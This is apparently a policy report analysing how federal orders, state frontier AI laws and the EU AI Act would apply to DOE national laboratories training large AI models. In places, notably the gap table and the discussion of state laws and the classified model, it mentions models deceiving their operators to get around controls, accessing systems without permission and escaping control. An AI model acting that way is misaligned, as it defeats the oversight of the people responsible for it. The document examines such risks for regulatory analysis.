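Argonne's October 2025 announcement of the future machines, Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*, listed training frontier models for open science among their purposes. The notice for a February 2026 talk by Rick Stevens, *Decoding the Genesis Mission* (2026), promised foundation models trained on several kinds of scientific data at an "unprecedented scale". Solstice would make that promise plausible. Most training software supports the chips it would use, so Argonne would no longer have to maintain its own version for Intel hardware. The whole machine could pass 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. That would be a large request for machine time but not an absurd one, since supercomputing centres already set aside time for exceptional jobs.

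That argument depends on a machine with no announced funding, and on its owners giving up two weeks of income. On existing hardware, a laboratory would have to take over El Capitan for two and a half months or Aurora for nearly four, at an efficiency no laboratory team has sustained at that scale. Neither seems likely without an order from the Secretary of Energy or the President. The United States has given such orders for weapons programmes, so this is a judgement about priorities more than about engineering. But the Genesis order calls for domain models, and nobody in charge has publicly asked a laboratory for a general model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

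DOE may also not need to train a frontier-scale model, since ModCon has planned its work around tuning companies' models, which takes far less compute. Models that predict weather or the energies of molecules have proved useful with a small fraction of the compute of a frontier run, and Lux's three announced projects take a similar approach. A general model trained late and on mostly public text would duplicate what DOE can already get from several companies, and would take resources away from the data preparation that only DOE can do.

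The weak point in this argument is dependence on the supplier. A company can raise its prices, change its model or decide not to work on nuclear weapons. Open weights protect a laboratory against some of that, but the next good model may not be open. If DOE came to think its suppliers might cut it off, the case for its own large model would become much stronger. The consortium's growing membership and the pledges of free access make a cutoff look unlikely for now, but the several suppliers competing for DOE's attention today may not be doing so in ten years.

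Stevens's argument for FASST from expertise does not depend on matching the leading companies. Engineers who have taken one large model from raw data to release know where the dangerous decisions are, and they could learn much of this from a training run of 10^25 FLOP. All of Lux, running at 35% of peak, could complete that run in 33 days, using less than a quarter of the Genesis Mission's yearly share of the machine. The run would be about 60 times larger than any that a DOE machine is publicly known to have finished, and the first by a laboratory to reach the lower of the two compute thresholds that lawmakers have used.

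## Federal rules a laboratory would have to follow

Suppose Oak Ridge spent a month on Lux training a general model with 10^25 FLOP and then wanted to publish the weights. Federal rules would require the laboratory to protect the computer from intruders, keep classified material out of a public model and get approval for foreign colleagues to join the project. No current federal rule would clearly require it to find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Most of these rules are meant to protect secrets, workers and government computers, and many are older than large AI models.

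### The lapsed duty to report at 10^26 FLOP

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 came closest to a federal safety duty based on training compute. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry, to require companies to report on their most powerful models. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to report how they protected the weights from theft and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour, but they could still release a model that performed badly. The subjects listed for those tests included help with biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws and self-replication.

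It is unclear whether a laboratory's contractor counted as a company, because it trains models on the government's behalf. Under a separate requirement, any organisation that acquired a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second had to report it. At the 16-bit speeds given earlier, Solstice would have exceeded that threshold at 2.5 × 10^20, and El Capitan would have reached less than half of it.

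The biological threshold would have mattered sooner, because a protein model that used slightly more compute than Argonne's largest finished language-model run would have crossed it.

The Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from AI developers in September 2024 but had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025. No later federal order seems to have restored a compute threshold for developers. The thresholds still in force come from state and European law.

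### Security clauses in the Genesis order

Executive Order 14363, which created the Genesis Mission, requires the Secretary of Energy to run the mission's platform in line with classification, supply-chain and cybersecurity standards. Outside partners must follow uniform rules for access to data, models and computers, including export controls, and DOE must vet those partners to "the highest standards".

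These clauses control who can use the platform and what they can take from it. A laboratory could meet all of them with a model that gives good advice on making nerve agents, if only vetted people used it. The Secretary's annual report must cover matters such as research results, partnerships and student participation, but it need not include test results or safety incidents. The President can enforce the order by instructing the Secretary, but nobody outside the government can enforce it, because it creates no rights that a court would uphold.

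Congress has gone further in requiring DOE to share models than in requiring it to test them. Section 50404 of the 2025 tax and spending law funds the "self-improving" models that ModCon is developing. In a notice about the section, the Department of Energy (2025) wrote that it must provide these models to the scientific community. The section does not require safety testing as part of that duty.

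### Memorandum M-25-21 and the contractor exception

The main government-wide rule on AI is the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and assess its likely effects before using it, and must stop using it if the system does not comply.

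Memorandum M-25-21 takes its definition of "agency" from a statute that excludes "Government-owned contractor-operated facilities", a category that includes every national laboratory except the National Energy Technology Laboratory. The memorandum would therefore apply directly to that laboratory but not to Oak Ridge, even if both trained the same model.

DOE is an agency, and M-25-21 covers AI that others develop on an agency's behalf, so a laboratory that builds a tool for DOE officials would probably have to meet the memorandum's requirements. The memorandum does not cover the use of AI for basic or applied research, unless the research is meant to produce a particular application for an agency. AuroraGPT would probably be exempt as a research project, but a version that DOE used to decide which power plants to inspect might not be.

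The larger gap is that M-25-21 classifies AI by its use, regardless of what else it can do. A model that could help design a pathogen is not high-impact if it only answers chemists' questions, because no official decision depends on it. A much weaker model could be high-impact if it ranked power plants for inspection.

DOE's chief AI officer decides how these rules apply and can waive them if compliance would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days and publish a summary. The budget office can ask for records, but the memorandum gives the public no enforceable rights.

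M-25-21 also requires agencies to share the code they develop, including model weights, across the government and, where practicable, to publish AI code as open source. They may withhold it if publication would create "an identifiable risk" to national security or public safety. This exception could justify keeping a dangerous model private, but it doesn't require anyone to check whether a model is dangerous. The memorandum asks agencies to aim for models that need less data and computing, which is hard to reconcile with a frontier-scale training run.

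### DOE's AI policy and its rules for suppliers

DOE's policy *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, adopted in December 2025, repeats M-25-21's exemption for research but does not extend it to projects that develop applications for use by the department or the nation, "such as the Genesis Mission". The policy therefore covers Genesis models, even if M-25-21 would have exempted some of them.

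For a model developed inside DOE, a security official must approve a "rigorous security assessment" and accept the remaining risk, and DOE's chief AI officer must approve any high-impact use. The assessment covers the security of the computer system and the data. The policy does not require testing models for dangerous knowledge, but it does require training staff to recognise and report malicious outputs. This training could help once a model is in use, if the person who gets a dangerous answer is willing to report it.

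It's also unclear how much of the policy applies to the people who would train the model. The policy covers DOE's own staff, including those stationed at laboratories, and leaves contractors' use of AI under existing rules. But it gives duties to the laboratories' security officers, most of whom work for contractors.

DOE is stricter with companies that sell it AI than with its own laboratories. Its procurement letter, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), requires an impact assessment before purchase and tests for accuracy, bias and security flaws before use. Suppliers must document their models and report updates, and DOE can end the contract if they break the terms. The letter excludes the laboratories' operating contracts for now because DOE found the policy hard to apply to research. DOE has promised further guidance.

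Of the rules in these documents, the letter's "truth-seeking" principle comes closest to addressing deception. It requires a language model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty, so a model that invents references would violate it. But the principle concerns answers to users' questions, and the letter's tests check for political bias and changes in performance. A model that answered every history question correctly but concealed its own actions from its operators could pass those tests.

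### Orders in the operating contract

The rules that affect laboratories most directly are the DOE orders listed in their operating contracts. *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*, the list for Fermilab, DOE's particle-physics laboratory near Chicago, includes orders on cybersecurity, privacy, emergency management and access by foreign nationals. DOE adds or replaces an order by modifying the contract. The current order on access by foreign nationals took effect at Fermilab in April 2026 through modification 52, and by August the list had reached modification 62.

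DOE could impose a new rule on training large models fairly easily, because it could write an order and add it to each laboratory's contract without a vote in Congress. It could then enforce the order through the contractor's yearly appraisal. But DOE would also be the customer for the model, so it might be reluctant to penalise a contractor for delivering it quickly.

The cybersecurity order, O 205.1D, is the most relevant to AI. It would protect unreleased weights in the same way as other sensitive files. If a model accessed parts of the laboratory's network without permission, staff would presumably have to treat this as a security incident, much as they would if a person had done it. But a laboratory could follow ordinary cybersecurity practice without testing whether the model would try to gain such access.

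DOE's safety rules address some unauthorised actions before they happen. Its contracts require integrated safety management, under which the contractor must define the work, analyse its hazards, set controls, work within them and learn from the results. DOE developed this method for radiation, chemicals and heavy machinery. A laboratory that let an AI agent operate a furnace or mix reagents would have to analyse what could go wrong, and this would constrain the automated experiments planned under Genesis. The method does little to control the hazard of AI-generated text that someone uses elsewhere.

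The Department of Energy (DOE) is reducing its directives. According to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026), the first phase revised or cancelled about 58 of them, 34 of which were in that laboratory's contract. DOE's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) presents the changes as giving scientists more time for research while keeping strong protections for workers, the public and nuclear security, and does not mention AI. An order on model hazards would add a burden while DOE is publicizing its efforts to remove them.

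### Nuclear secrets that a model works out for itself

The classification rules in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 are the only binding rules that clearly apply to what a model can do. The Act defines Restricted Data as information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the material in them, or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Such information is classified from the moment it exists, even if no official has marked it. If a model combined public papers into a working detail of a warhead, its answer could therefore be Restricted Data even if the model had never been trained on classified information.

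Courts have never fully settled how far this goes. In 1979 the government sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, to stop an article on the hydrogen bomb written without access to classified documents. A federal judge blocked publication for about six months. The government then dropped the case because others had published similar material, so no higher court decided the question.

A laboratory has less room than a magazine to defend publishing Restricted Data, since its contract requires it to protect that data and DOE can fine it for failing to. If its staff knew that a model could produce weapons information, they could hardly publish the weights. But this depends on their knowing, and the Atomic Energy Act does not require them to test the model. A reviewer who confirms that all the training data is unclassified has not shown that the model's answers will be unclassified too.

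DOE's generative AI policy mainly covers what staff put into models. Staff who are unsure whether something is classified must ask a classification official before giving it to a model. If a model outputs controlled information, they follow the usual "spillage" procedure for containing a secret that has reached the wrong system. This works on a laboratory's own network but would not help with an open model that people had already downloaded.

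Chemical and biological weapons have no equivalent of Restricted Data. Information about them is classified only if an official decides it should be, and much of it is published in ordinary scientific journals.

### Export control and release review

Through the NNSA, DOE also controls exports of unclassified nuclear technology under a regulation known as Part 810. Sharing reactor technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, so a laboratory would have to check who could use a model tuned on reactor designs. Idaho's Prometheus team, which applies AI to nuclear power, might have to do this. But Part 810 exempts publicly available technology and the results of fundamental research, so it has little effect on a model trained on published papers.

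In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The rule exempted open weights. In May 2025, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

Before a laboratory publishes a report, dataset or program, its staff check it for classified, export-controlled, private or proprietary material. DOE's current order on research results, *Scientific and Technical Information Management* (2026), makes prompt public release the default, within legal, security and privacy limits. A trained model is harder to check than a report because its weights are billions of numbers, and reading them reveals almost nothing about what the model knows.

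Under M-25-21, agencies should assess whether a model may reveal sensitive details of its training data, and should not assume that the model and the data pose the same risks. A laboratory that took this seriously would test the model's responses at length before releasing it. It could use the same tests to check whether the model would help with weapons or hacking, though that is not part of the memorandum's guidance.

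### Models for national security

Most of the AI rules above do not apply to national security systems. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summarises the legal definition of these as federal information systems that involve intelligence, military command, national security cryptography or equipment that is part of a weapon. M-25-21 and DOE's generative AI policy do not cover AI that is a component of such a system, and the procurement letter only encourages its use there. A language model that Livermore trained on El Capitan for weapons work would probably be exempt, but strict classification and cybersecurity rules would still apply.

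Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 was meant to fill this gap. It directed the NNSA to lead classified testing of AI models for nuclear and radiological risks, and told DOE to try out frontier-scale training across separate computing sites. An accompanying framework prohibited some uses of AI, including removing humans from decisions about launching nuclear weapons, and required agencies to assess the risks of other uses. The memorandum was mostly about how agencies would use AI, but it was the only federal document of its time to address both testing models for weapons risks and DOE's plans to train them.

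It is unclear whether agencies still follow the 2024 memorandum. In January 2025 Trump ordered a review of the policies made under Biden's 2023 order, which had called for the memorandum. M-25-21 and DOE's 2026 procurement letter both refer readers to guidance on national security systems, but the examples they give are older Pentagon and intelligence documents, not the memorandum. That does not show that anyone revoked it. Still, a laboratory could not safely assume that it sets the standard.

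### What the companies have promised

The federal government's newest measures address dangerous abilities, but they are voluntary and designed for companies. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, concerns hacking. According to the law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury and two security agencies had 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, and would also set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

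Because this threshold depends on ability, a laboratory's model could cross it with far less than 10^26 FLOP. That matters for Arcee's planned Genesis-Science-1, which is supposed to repair unfamiliar code and work for long periods. Developers of covered models can give the government access 30 days before release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). The order disclaims any power to require a licence or advance approval, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The four departments JURIST names in the section that sets up this arrangement do not include Energy. Presumably, a laboratory could volunteer its model, or the Secretary of Energy could tell it to.

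In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which covers more than hacking, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX committed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. On 3 December they set deadlines with the administration, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the end of 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for controls that monitor models' alignment and ensure that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. A committee of independent board members should also have met by then to review compliance.

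No binding federal rule requires a laboratory to do this. DOE's yearly appraisal and its inspector general give a laboratory more outside scrutiny than most companies get, but neither is specifically meant to check whether a model exceeds its permissions. The six signers do not include DOE, any laboratory contractor, or Arcee.

The accord is weak because a company that missed a deadline would face no legal penalty. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for those who never signed. DOE could hold the laboratories to the accord's terms more firmly than the White House can hold the companies, by writing those terms into the laboratories' contracts.

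On the day of the accord, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the government's vocabulary. The order changes no statute, and for now the two terms have the same legal meaning. According to Arnold & Porter, the President's science adviser had until late November to propose a new statutory definition, and the order does not require anyone to publish the proposal. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, some laboratory models could fall outside the laws behind M-25-21, while a broader one could bring in simulation tools that nobody now treats as AI.

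For an unclassified model trained by a contractor-run laboratory, these are the federal rules that come closest to each hazard:

| Hazard | Closest federal rule | Who enforces it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of unreleased weights | DOE cybersecurity order | DOE, through the contract | Ends when the laboratory publishes the weights |
| Leaks of sensitive training data | Classification rules and release review | DOE and the laboratory | Reviewers cannot read a model's weights as they would a report |
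| Help with nuclear weapons | Atomic Energy Act | DOE and federal prosecutors | No required test of the model |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Exception in M-25-21 that allows agencies to withhold code | DOE's chief AI officer | No duty to look for the risk |
| Help with cyberattacks | Executive Order 14409 | Nobody, since it is voluntary | Energy absent from JURIST's list of departments |
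| Deception of the model's operators | None; "truth-seeking" terms cover purchased models | DOE, for its suppliers | Operating contracts left out |
| Unauthorised action on computers | DOE cybersecurity order | DOE, through the contract | No test for whether the model would attempt it |
| Accidents with automated equipment | Integrated safety management | DOE, through the contract | Designed for physical work, with no test of the model itself |
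| Bad official decisions based on the model | M-25-21 and DOE's generative AI policy | DOE's chief AI officer and the White House budget office | Exemptions, waivers and uncertain reach over contractors |

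## Whether state and European AI laws reach a federal laboratory

No federal rule clearly requires a laboratory to find out whether its model could help someone make a weapon. Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to look for such dangers. The legislators had companies in mind, and none of the laws makes clear whether a DOE laboratory counts as a developer. Whether a law applies to a laboratory depends on its definitions and, for the state laws, on a constitutional doctrine that limits what states can demand of the federal government.

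### Three similar state laws

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained or started to train such a model, and a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

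Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, covering matters such as intended uses, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. A large developer must also publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, summarise its risk assessments at release, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using the model internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident by giving expert help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control.

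These duties would fill some of the gaps in DOE's own rules. For example, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. No federal rule covers that hazard for models that a laboratory trains itself. But the state laws only require developers to write and follow their own rules, and do not set a level of danger at which a developer must withhold a model.

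New York and Illinois copied most of this. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* took its current form in an amendment the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois details below come from the state Senate's engrossed text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

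| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Meaning of "person" | Not defined | Individuals, companies and other nongovernmental groups | Same as New York |
| Exemption for universities | None | Academic research at New York colleges | None |
| Federal government | Its lawful activity is not a catastrophic risk | Same | Same |
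| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Largest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Whether an operating contractor is a developer

DOE itself falls outside the New York and Illinois laws because it is a government body. So would the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the government runs with its own staff. California's law doesn't define "person", but courts often interpret that word in statutes to exclude governments.

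Private contractors run most of the laboratories, and they look much more like developers than the Department of Energy does. UT-Battelle, which runs Oak Ridge, and UChicago Argonne are both limited liability companies, a legal form that the New York and Illinois laws list by name, and their employees would train the models. The University of California, a state institution, holds the Lawrence Berkeley contract directly. The university is probably not a "nongovernmental organization" under the New York or Illinois law, so two laboratories that train identical models could have different duties.

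New York's exemption for academic research would not help UChicago Argonne or UT-Battelle, since it covers only accredited colleges in New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that California has no such exemption. California's law, SB 53, makes representatives of the laboratories eligible for a consortium to plan a public computing cluster, but it neither names the laboratories as developers nor exempts them.

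The $500 million revenue test matters because the main penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large developers. A smaller developer would still have to report incidents, but a state attorney general could not use those clauses to fine it for not reporting them.

None of the three laws defines "gross revenues", and a contractor's total depends on whether the costs that DOE reimburses count. If they do, the contractors at Oak Ridge and Argonne both easily exceed $500 million. If only the fee counts, the threshold is much harder to reach. Fees average less than 1% of a laboratory's operating budget at the Office of Science. At that rate, a contractor would need a budget above $50 billion to earn $500 million, about six times what the House proposed for the whole Office of Science in 2027.

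The affiliate rule could decide the matter for Argonne, because the University of Chicago controls UChicago Argonne and has revenues in the billions of dollars. UT-Battelle is harder to classify. An affiliate has to control the company, but the University of Tennessee and Battelle, a non-profit research organisation, own UT-Battelle equally, and it is debatable whether either controls it.

Most of what DOE plans to do would fall outside these laws anyway. A weather or materials model is not a foundation model under them, whatever its size, because it lacks general-purpose output. It is less clear how the laws treat a laboratory that fine-tunes a company's model. California counts the computing used for both the original training run and later fine-tuning, so a tuned copy of a frontier model is still a frontier model. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough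 computing to meet the frontier threshold. A laboratory that tuned such a model with a thousandth of the original computing would probably not be a frontier developer.

### Intergovernmental immunity

Courts have drawn the doctrine of intergovernmental immunity from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which places federal law above state law. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Washington* (2022), a state may not directly regulate the federal government, and its laws may not discriminate against that government or the companies that work for it. A law discriminates if it singles them out for worse treatment or burdens them because of their government status.

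The case concerned Hanford, the DOE site in Washington State that once made plutonium for nuclear weapons. According to NAAG's *Supreme Court Report*, a digest from the association of state attorneys general, a 2018 state law presumed that certain illnesses among federal contract workers at Hanford came from their work, which made it easier for them to claim compensation. The law covered no other workers. The state relied on a federal statute that lets states apply their workers' compensation laws on federal land. Two lower courts agreed with the state, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed.

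The federal government accepted that some state law applies to its contractors. Its lawyer told the Supreme Court that Washington State could apply its ordinary compensation rules evenhandedly at federal sites, but could not impose "uniquely onerous burdens" there. Even that permission came from Congress, through a statute that, as quoted in the Justice Department's brief, allows compensation laws to apply "in the same way and to the same extent" as elsewhere in the state.

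The three AI laws do not single out federal contractors, so they mostly avoid Washington State's mistake. New York's law has one weak point, its exemption for Empire AI, a research consortium the state helps fund. The Supreme Court has struck down state taxes that exempted people who dealt with the state but not those who dealt with the federal government. Brookhaven, the DOE laboratory on Long Island, could argue that New York is discriminating in the same way with AI research.

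A laboratory's stronger argument is that these laws regulate the federal government directly. In a 1988 case about a federally owned uranium plant in Ohio, run by the contractor Goodyear Atomic, the Supreme Court wrote that such a plant is protected from direct state regulation, even when a contractor runs it, unless Congress clearly permits the regulation. Ohio won only because Congress had permitted it for workers' compensation. Congress has not done the same for AI laws. The Center for Progressive Reform describes the immunity more broadly, as covering state law on federal property in general, but states can tax many contractors and apply some general laws to them.

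This argument is stronger against some duties in the AI laws than others. Illinois bars a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without first filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. That looks like a licence requirement, and in 1956 the Supreme Court stopped Arkansas from requiring a contractor building on an Air Force base to have a licence. Illinois's yearly audit would also interfere with how a laboratory works, because the auditor must see all reasonably necessary material. A duty to report a death after an accident would interfere much less.

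No court appears to have applied the doctrine to an AI safety law, and the outcome is uncertain. The older cases concern work on a particular site, whereas a published model can cause harm anywhere. A state could argue that it is regulating the model and its effects on residents, and leaving the laboratory's operations to DOE. The 1988 protection also depended partly on federal ownership of the plant, but private investors may own much of Solstice, Argonne's planned machine. A company that trains its own model on such a machine would have no obvious claim to immunity.

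### How the laws make room for Washington

All three laws exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. California added the exclusion by amendment, according to the Legislature's analysis of the bill. The exclusion clearly covers risks from the armed forces' lawful use of a model. It is less clear whether a contractor's training of a model for DOE is an activity "of" the government. If it is, most of the framework would have no risks left to address. A narrower reading seems better, under which the exclusion would not cover the risk that a stranger downloads a laboratory's model and uses it to design a pathogen.

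California's law also does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, such as a laboratory's operating contract. If DOE wrote into that contract that only the department may disclose a model's test results, the clause would displace part of the state law. A contract that did not address disclosure would not have this effect, and DOE's standard clause requires contractors to comply with applicable federal, state and local laws. The New York and Illinois laws have no comparable exception for contracts.

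DOE could also replace state reporting with its own. Each state can recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as its own, and a developer that follows it satisfies the state's duty to report incidents. A guidance document is much easier to write than a statute. The document must be meant to address catastrophic risk, so none of the DOE orders that now bind the laboratories seems suitable. Illinois would also require the federal rule to include independent audits.

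Congress could remove the problem by overriding the state laws, but it has not. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the main attempts so far have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute. The order, signed in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. If Illinois tried to fine Argonne's contractor, the task force would have good reason to step in and a better legal argument than in most of its other cases.

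The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, the subjects of these three laws. Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor, has proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes a Utah legislator's objection to a three-year limit on state action in a proposed federal law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that states may move faster than Congress. California published recommendations on 18 November for safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

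### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies to any "provider" that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The definition expressly includes public authorities and agencies as well as companies. It also covers any body that has a model developed for it and places it on the market under its own name. Whether DOE or UT-Battelle trained a model would therefore matter much less than it does in New York.

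The EU AI Act exempts public authorities outside the EU only for certain cooperation on law enforcement and justice, which suggests that the Act can otherwise apply to them. The US doctrine of intergovernmental immunity does not shield a federal laboratory from the Act, because it limits only US states.

The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin well below frontier scale. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model able to generate text, images or video is general-purpose. Huginn, trained on Frontier, used slightly more than that, and Argonne's largest finished AuroraGPT run used slightly less. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect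 the model from theft.

The EU also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which the state definitions do not mention. A laboratory that used a large model to write much of its training text could therefore cross 10^25 FLOP sooner than if only its main training run counted.

A provider that publishes a model's weights under a free and open licence, along with information about the model's design and use, can skip much of the technical documentation. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption does not cover larger models that are presumed to pose a systemic risk.

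A laboratory could try three ways out of the Act:

- **National security.** The Act excludes AI systems that people supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A model that chemists could also download would fail the word "exclusively".
- **Scientific research.** It excludes models built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A model for predicting fusion experiments might qualify. A general language model with public weights would have difficulty, because its users could do anything with it.
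- **Commercial activity.** Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. DOE could argue that a government laboratory sharing research is doing nothing commercial. This may be its best argument for a free release, though it would weaken if paying partners had helped to fund the model.

Tuning a company's model would rarely make a laboratory responsible for it in Europe either. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a new provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. The tuning DOE plans uses far less.

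### Three models under four laws

The classified model and the laboratory's open model in the table are each assumed to have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. The company's model is Genesis-Science-1 (GS1), with its compute estimated earlier from Arcee's previous model.

| Law | Classified model at Livermore, never released | Argonne model, weights published | GS1, trained by Arcee with laboratory material |
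|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Covered on paper, almost certainly displaced | Probably covered, subject to immunity | Below the threshold |
| New York RAISE Act | Outside its territory | Covered once available in New York, subject to immunity | Below the threshold |
| Illinois SB 315 | Little or no connection to the state | Covered on paper, with a strong immunity defence | Below the threshold |
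| EU AI Act | Outside | Probably covered, with systemic-risk duties | Covered, with light duties below 10^25 FLOP |

### The classified model

If Livermore's contractor trained a language model on weapons data, California's law would in principle apply even if the model were never released, because the law requires large developers to publish a framework and report on internal use. Developers may redact published documents for national security, but redaction would not be enough if the model's existence were secret.

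In practice, California would have almost no chance of enforcing these duties. The operating contract requires the laboratory to protect classified information, so a demand to send a summary to state officials without clearances would conflict with it. Weapons work is one of the clearest federal functions, and Livermore is a federal site. State officials would also have to learn that the model existed. The EU Act would not apply because nobody would have placed the model on the European market, so the Act's national security exclusion would not matter.

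This leaves no outside check on the model's dangers, although the public would face less risk than from a published model as long as the weights stayed secret. The main exception would be the model escaping its operators' control, which the federal classification rules were not written to address.

### The open model

An Argonne model with published weights would be the hardest case. If the laboratory trained it on Solstice, UChicago Argonne would be a company that had trained a frontier model in Illinois, and its parent university's revenue would probably put it over the revenue threshold. The text of the state's law would then require the company to file a statement with the state, publish a framework and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have to publish summaries of its tests for catastrophic risk before releasing the model.

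Other states could make similar claims. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, reads the California, New York and Illinois laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. On that reading, UT-Battelle could not avoid the laws by training in Tennessee. New York's text supports this reading for models deployed partly in New York, but California's has no clause on territory, so the firm's reading of that law is an interpretation.

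Illinois does not count sharing a model as deployment if the sharing is mainly for researching, developing or evaluating the model. A laboratory could use this exclusion to let outside safety researchers test a model before release. The exclusion would not cover chemists who used the model to study chemistry, or a public download page.

If the government owned the computer, Argonne's contractor would probably defeat the filing requirement and the fee on immunity grounds. It is harder to predict whether immunity would also defeat the requirement to publish risk summaries, which would reveal something about DOE's decisions but would not give Illinois a veto over them. Even if the contractor won, DOE could choose to publish the same information that large companies must, and the contract lets it require the contractor to do so.

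The EU could require more of the laboratory than any US state could, because the model would exceed the EU's systemic-risk threshold tenfold and so lose the exemptions for open models. A laboratory outside the EU would need a representative inside it, and its tests would have to satisfy the Commission. The laboratory could avoid these requirements with a licence that excluded Europeans, as Meta has done for some of its Llama models, but copies would still reach Europe.

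Enforcement would be awkward. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and DOE has no turnover in the ordinary sense. As a department of a foreign government, DOE could also claim immunity under international law. The contractor would be a more practical target, though fining a company that acted on DOE's instructions would quickly become a diplomatic dispute. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

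### The company's model

GS1 would probably use about a twentieth of the compute at which the state laws apply, and Arcee's revenue is probably far below $500 million. So none of the three laws would cover the model DOE is sponsoring, which would have public weights and be trained in unfamiliar code. California's legislators included a finding in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation.

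A larger company that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP with laboratory data would be an ordinary developer under the state laws. Using DOE's data would not make the company part of the government, and its immunity claim would be much weaker than a laboratory contractor's. California's exception for conflicting contracts could still apply, since the company's agreement with DOE might restrict what it could disclose.

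The company that trained a model would also keep these duties if it gave the finished model to DOE. An earlier version of New York's bill, posted on the New York Legislature's site, made whoever received full intellectual property rights in a model its responsible developer. The amended definitions, which take effect in January 2027, have no such clause.

Of the four, only the EU Act is likely to apply to GS1. Arcee is the obvious provider because it will train the model and release the weights. DOE could also be a provider, regardless of its agreement with Arcee, if it has had the model developed and puts it on the market under the department's name. The model is named after DOE's mission, and the department calls it its own first open-weight model.

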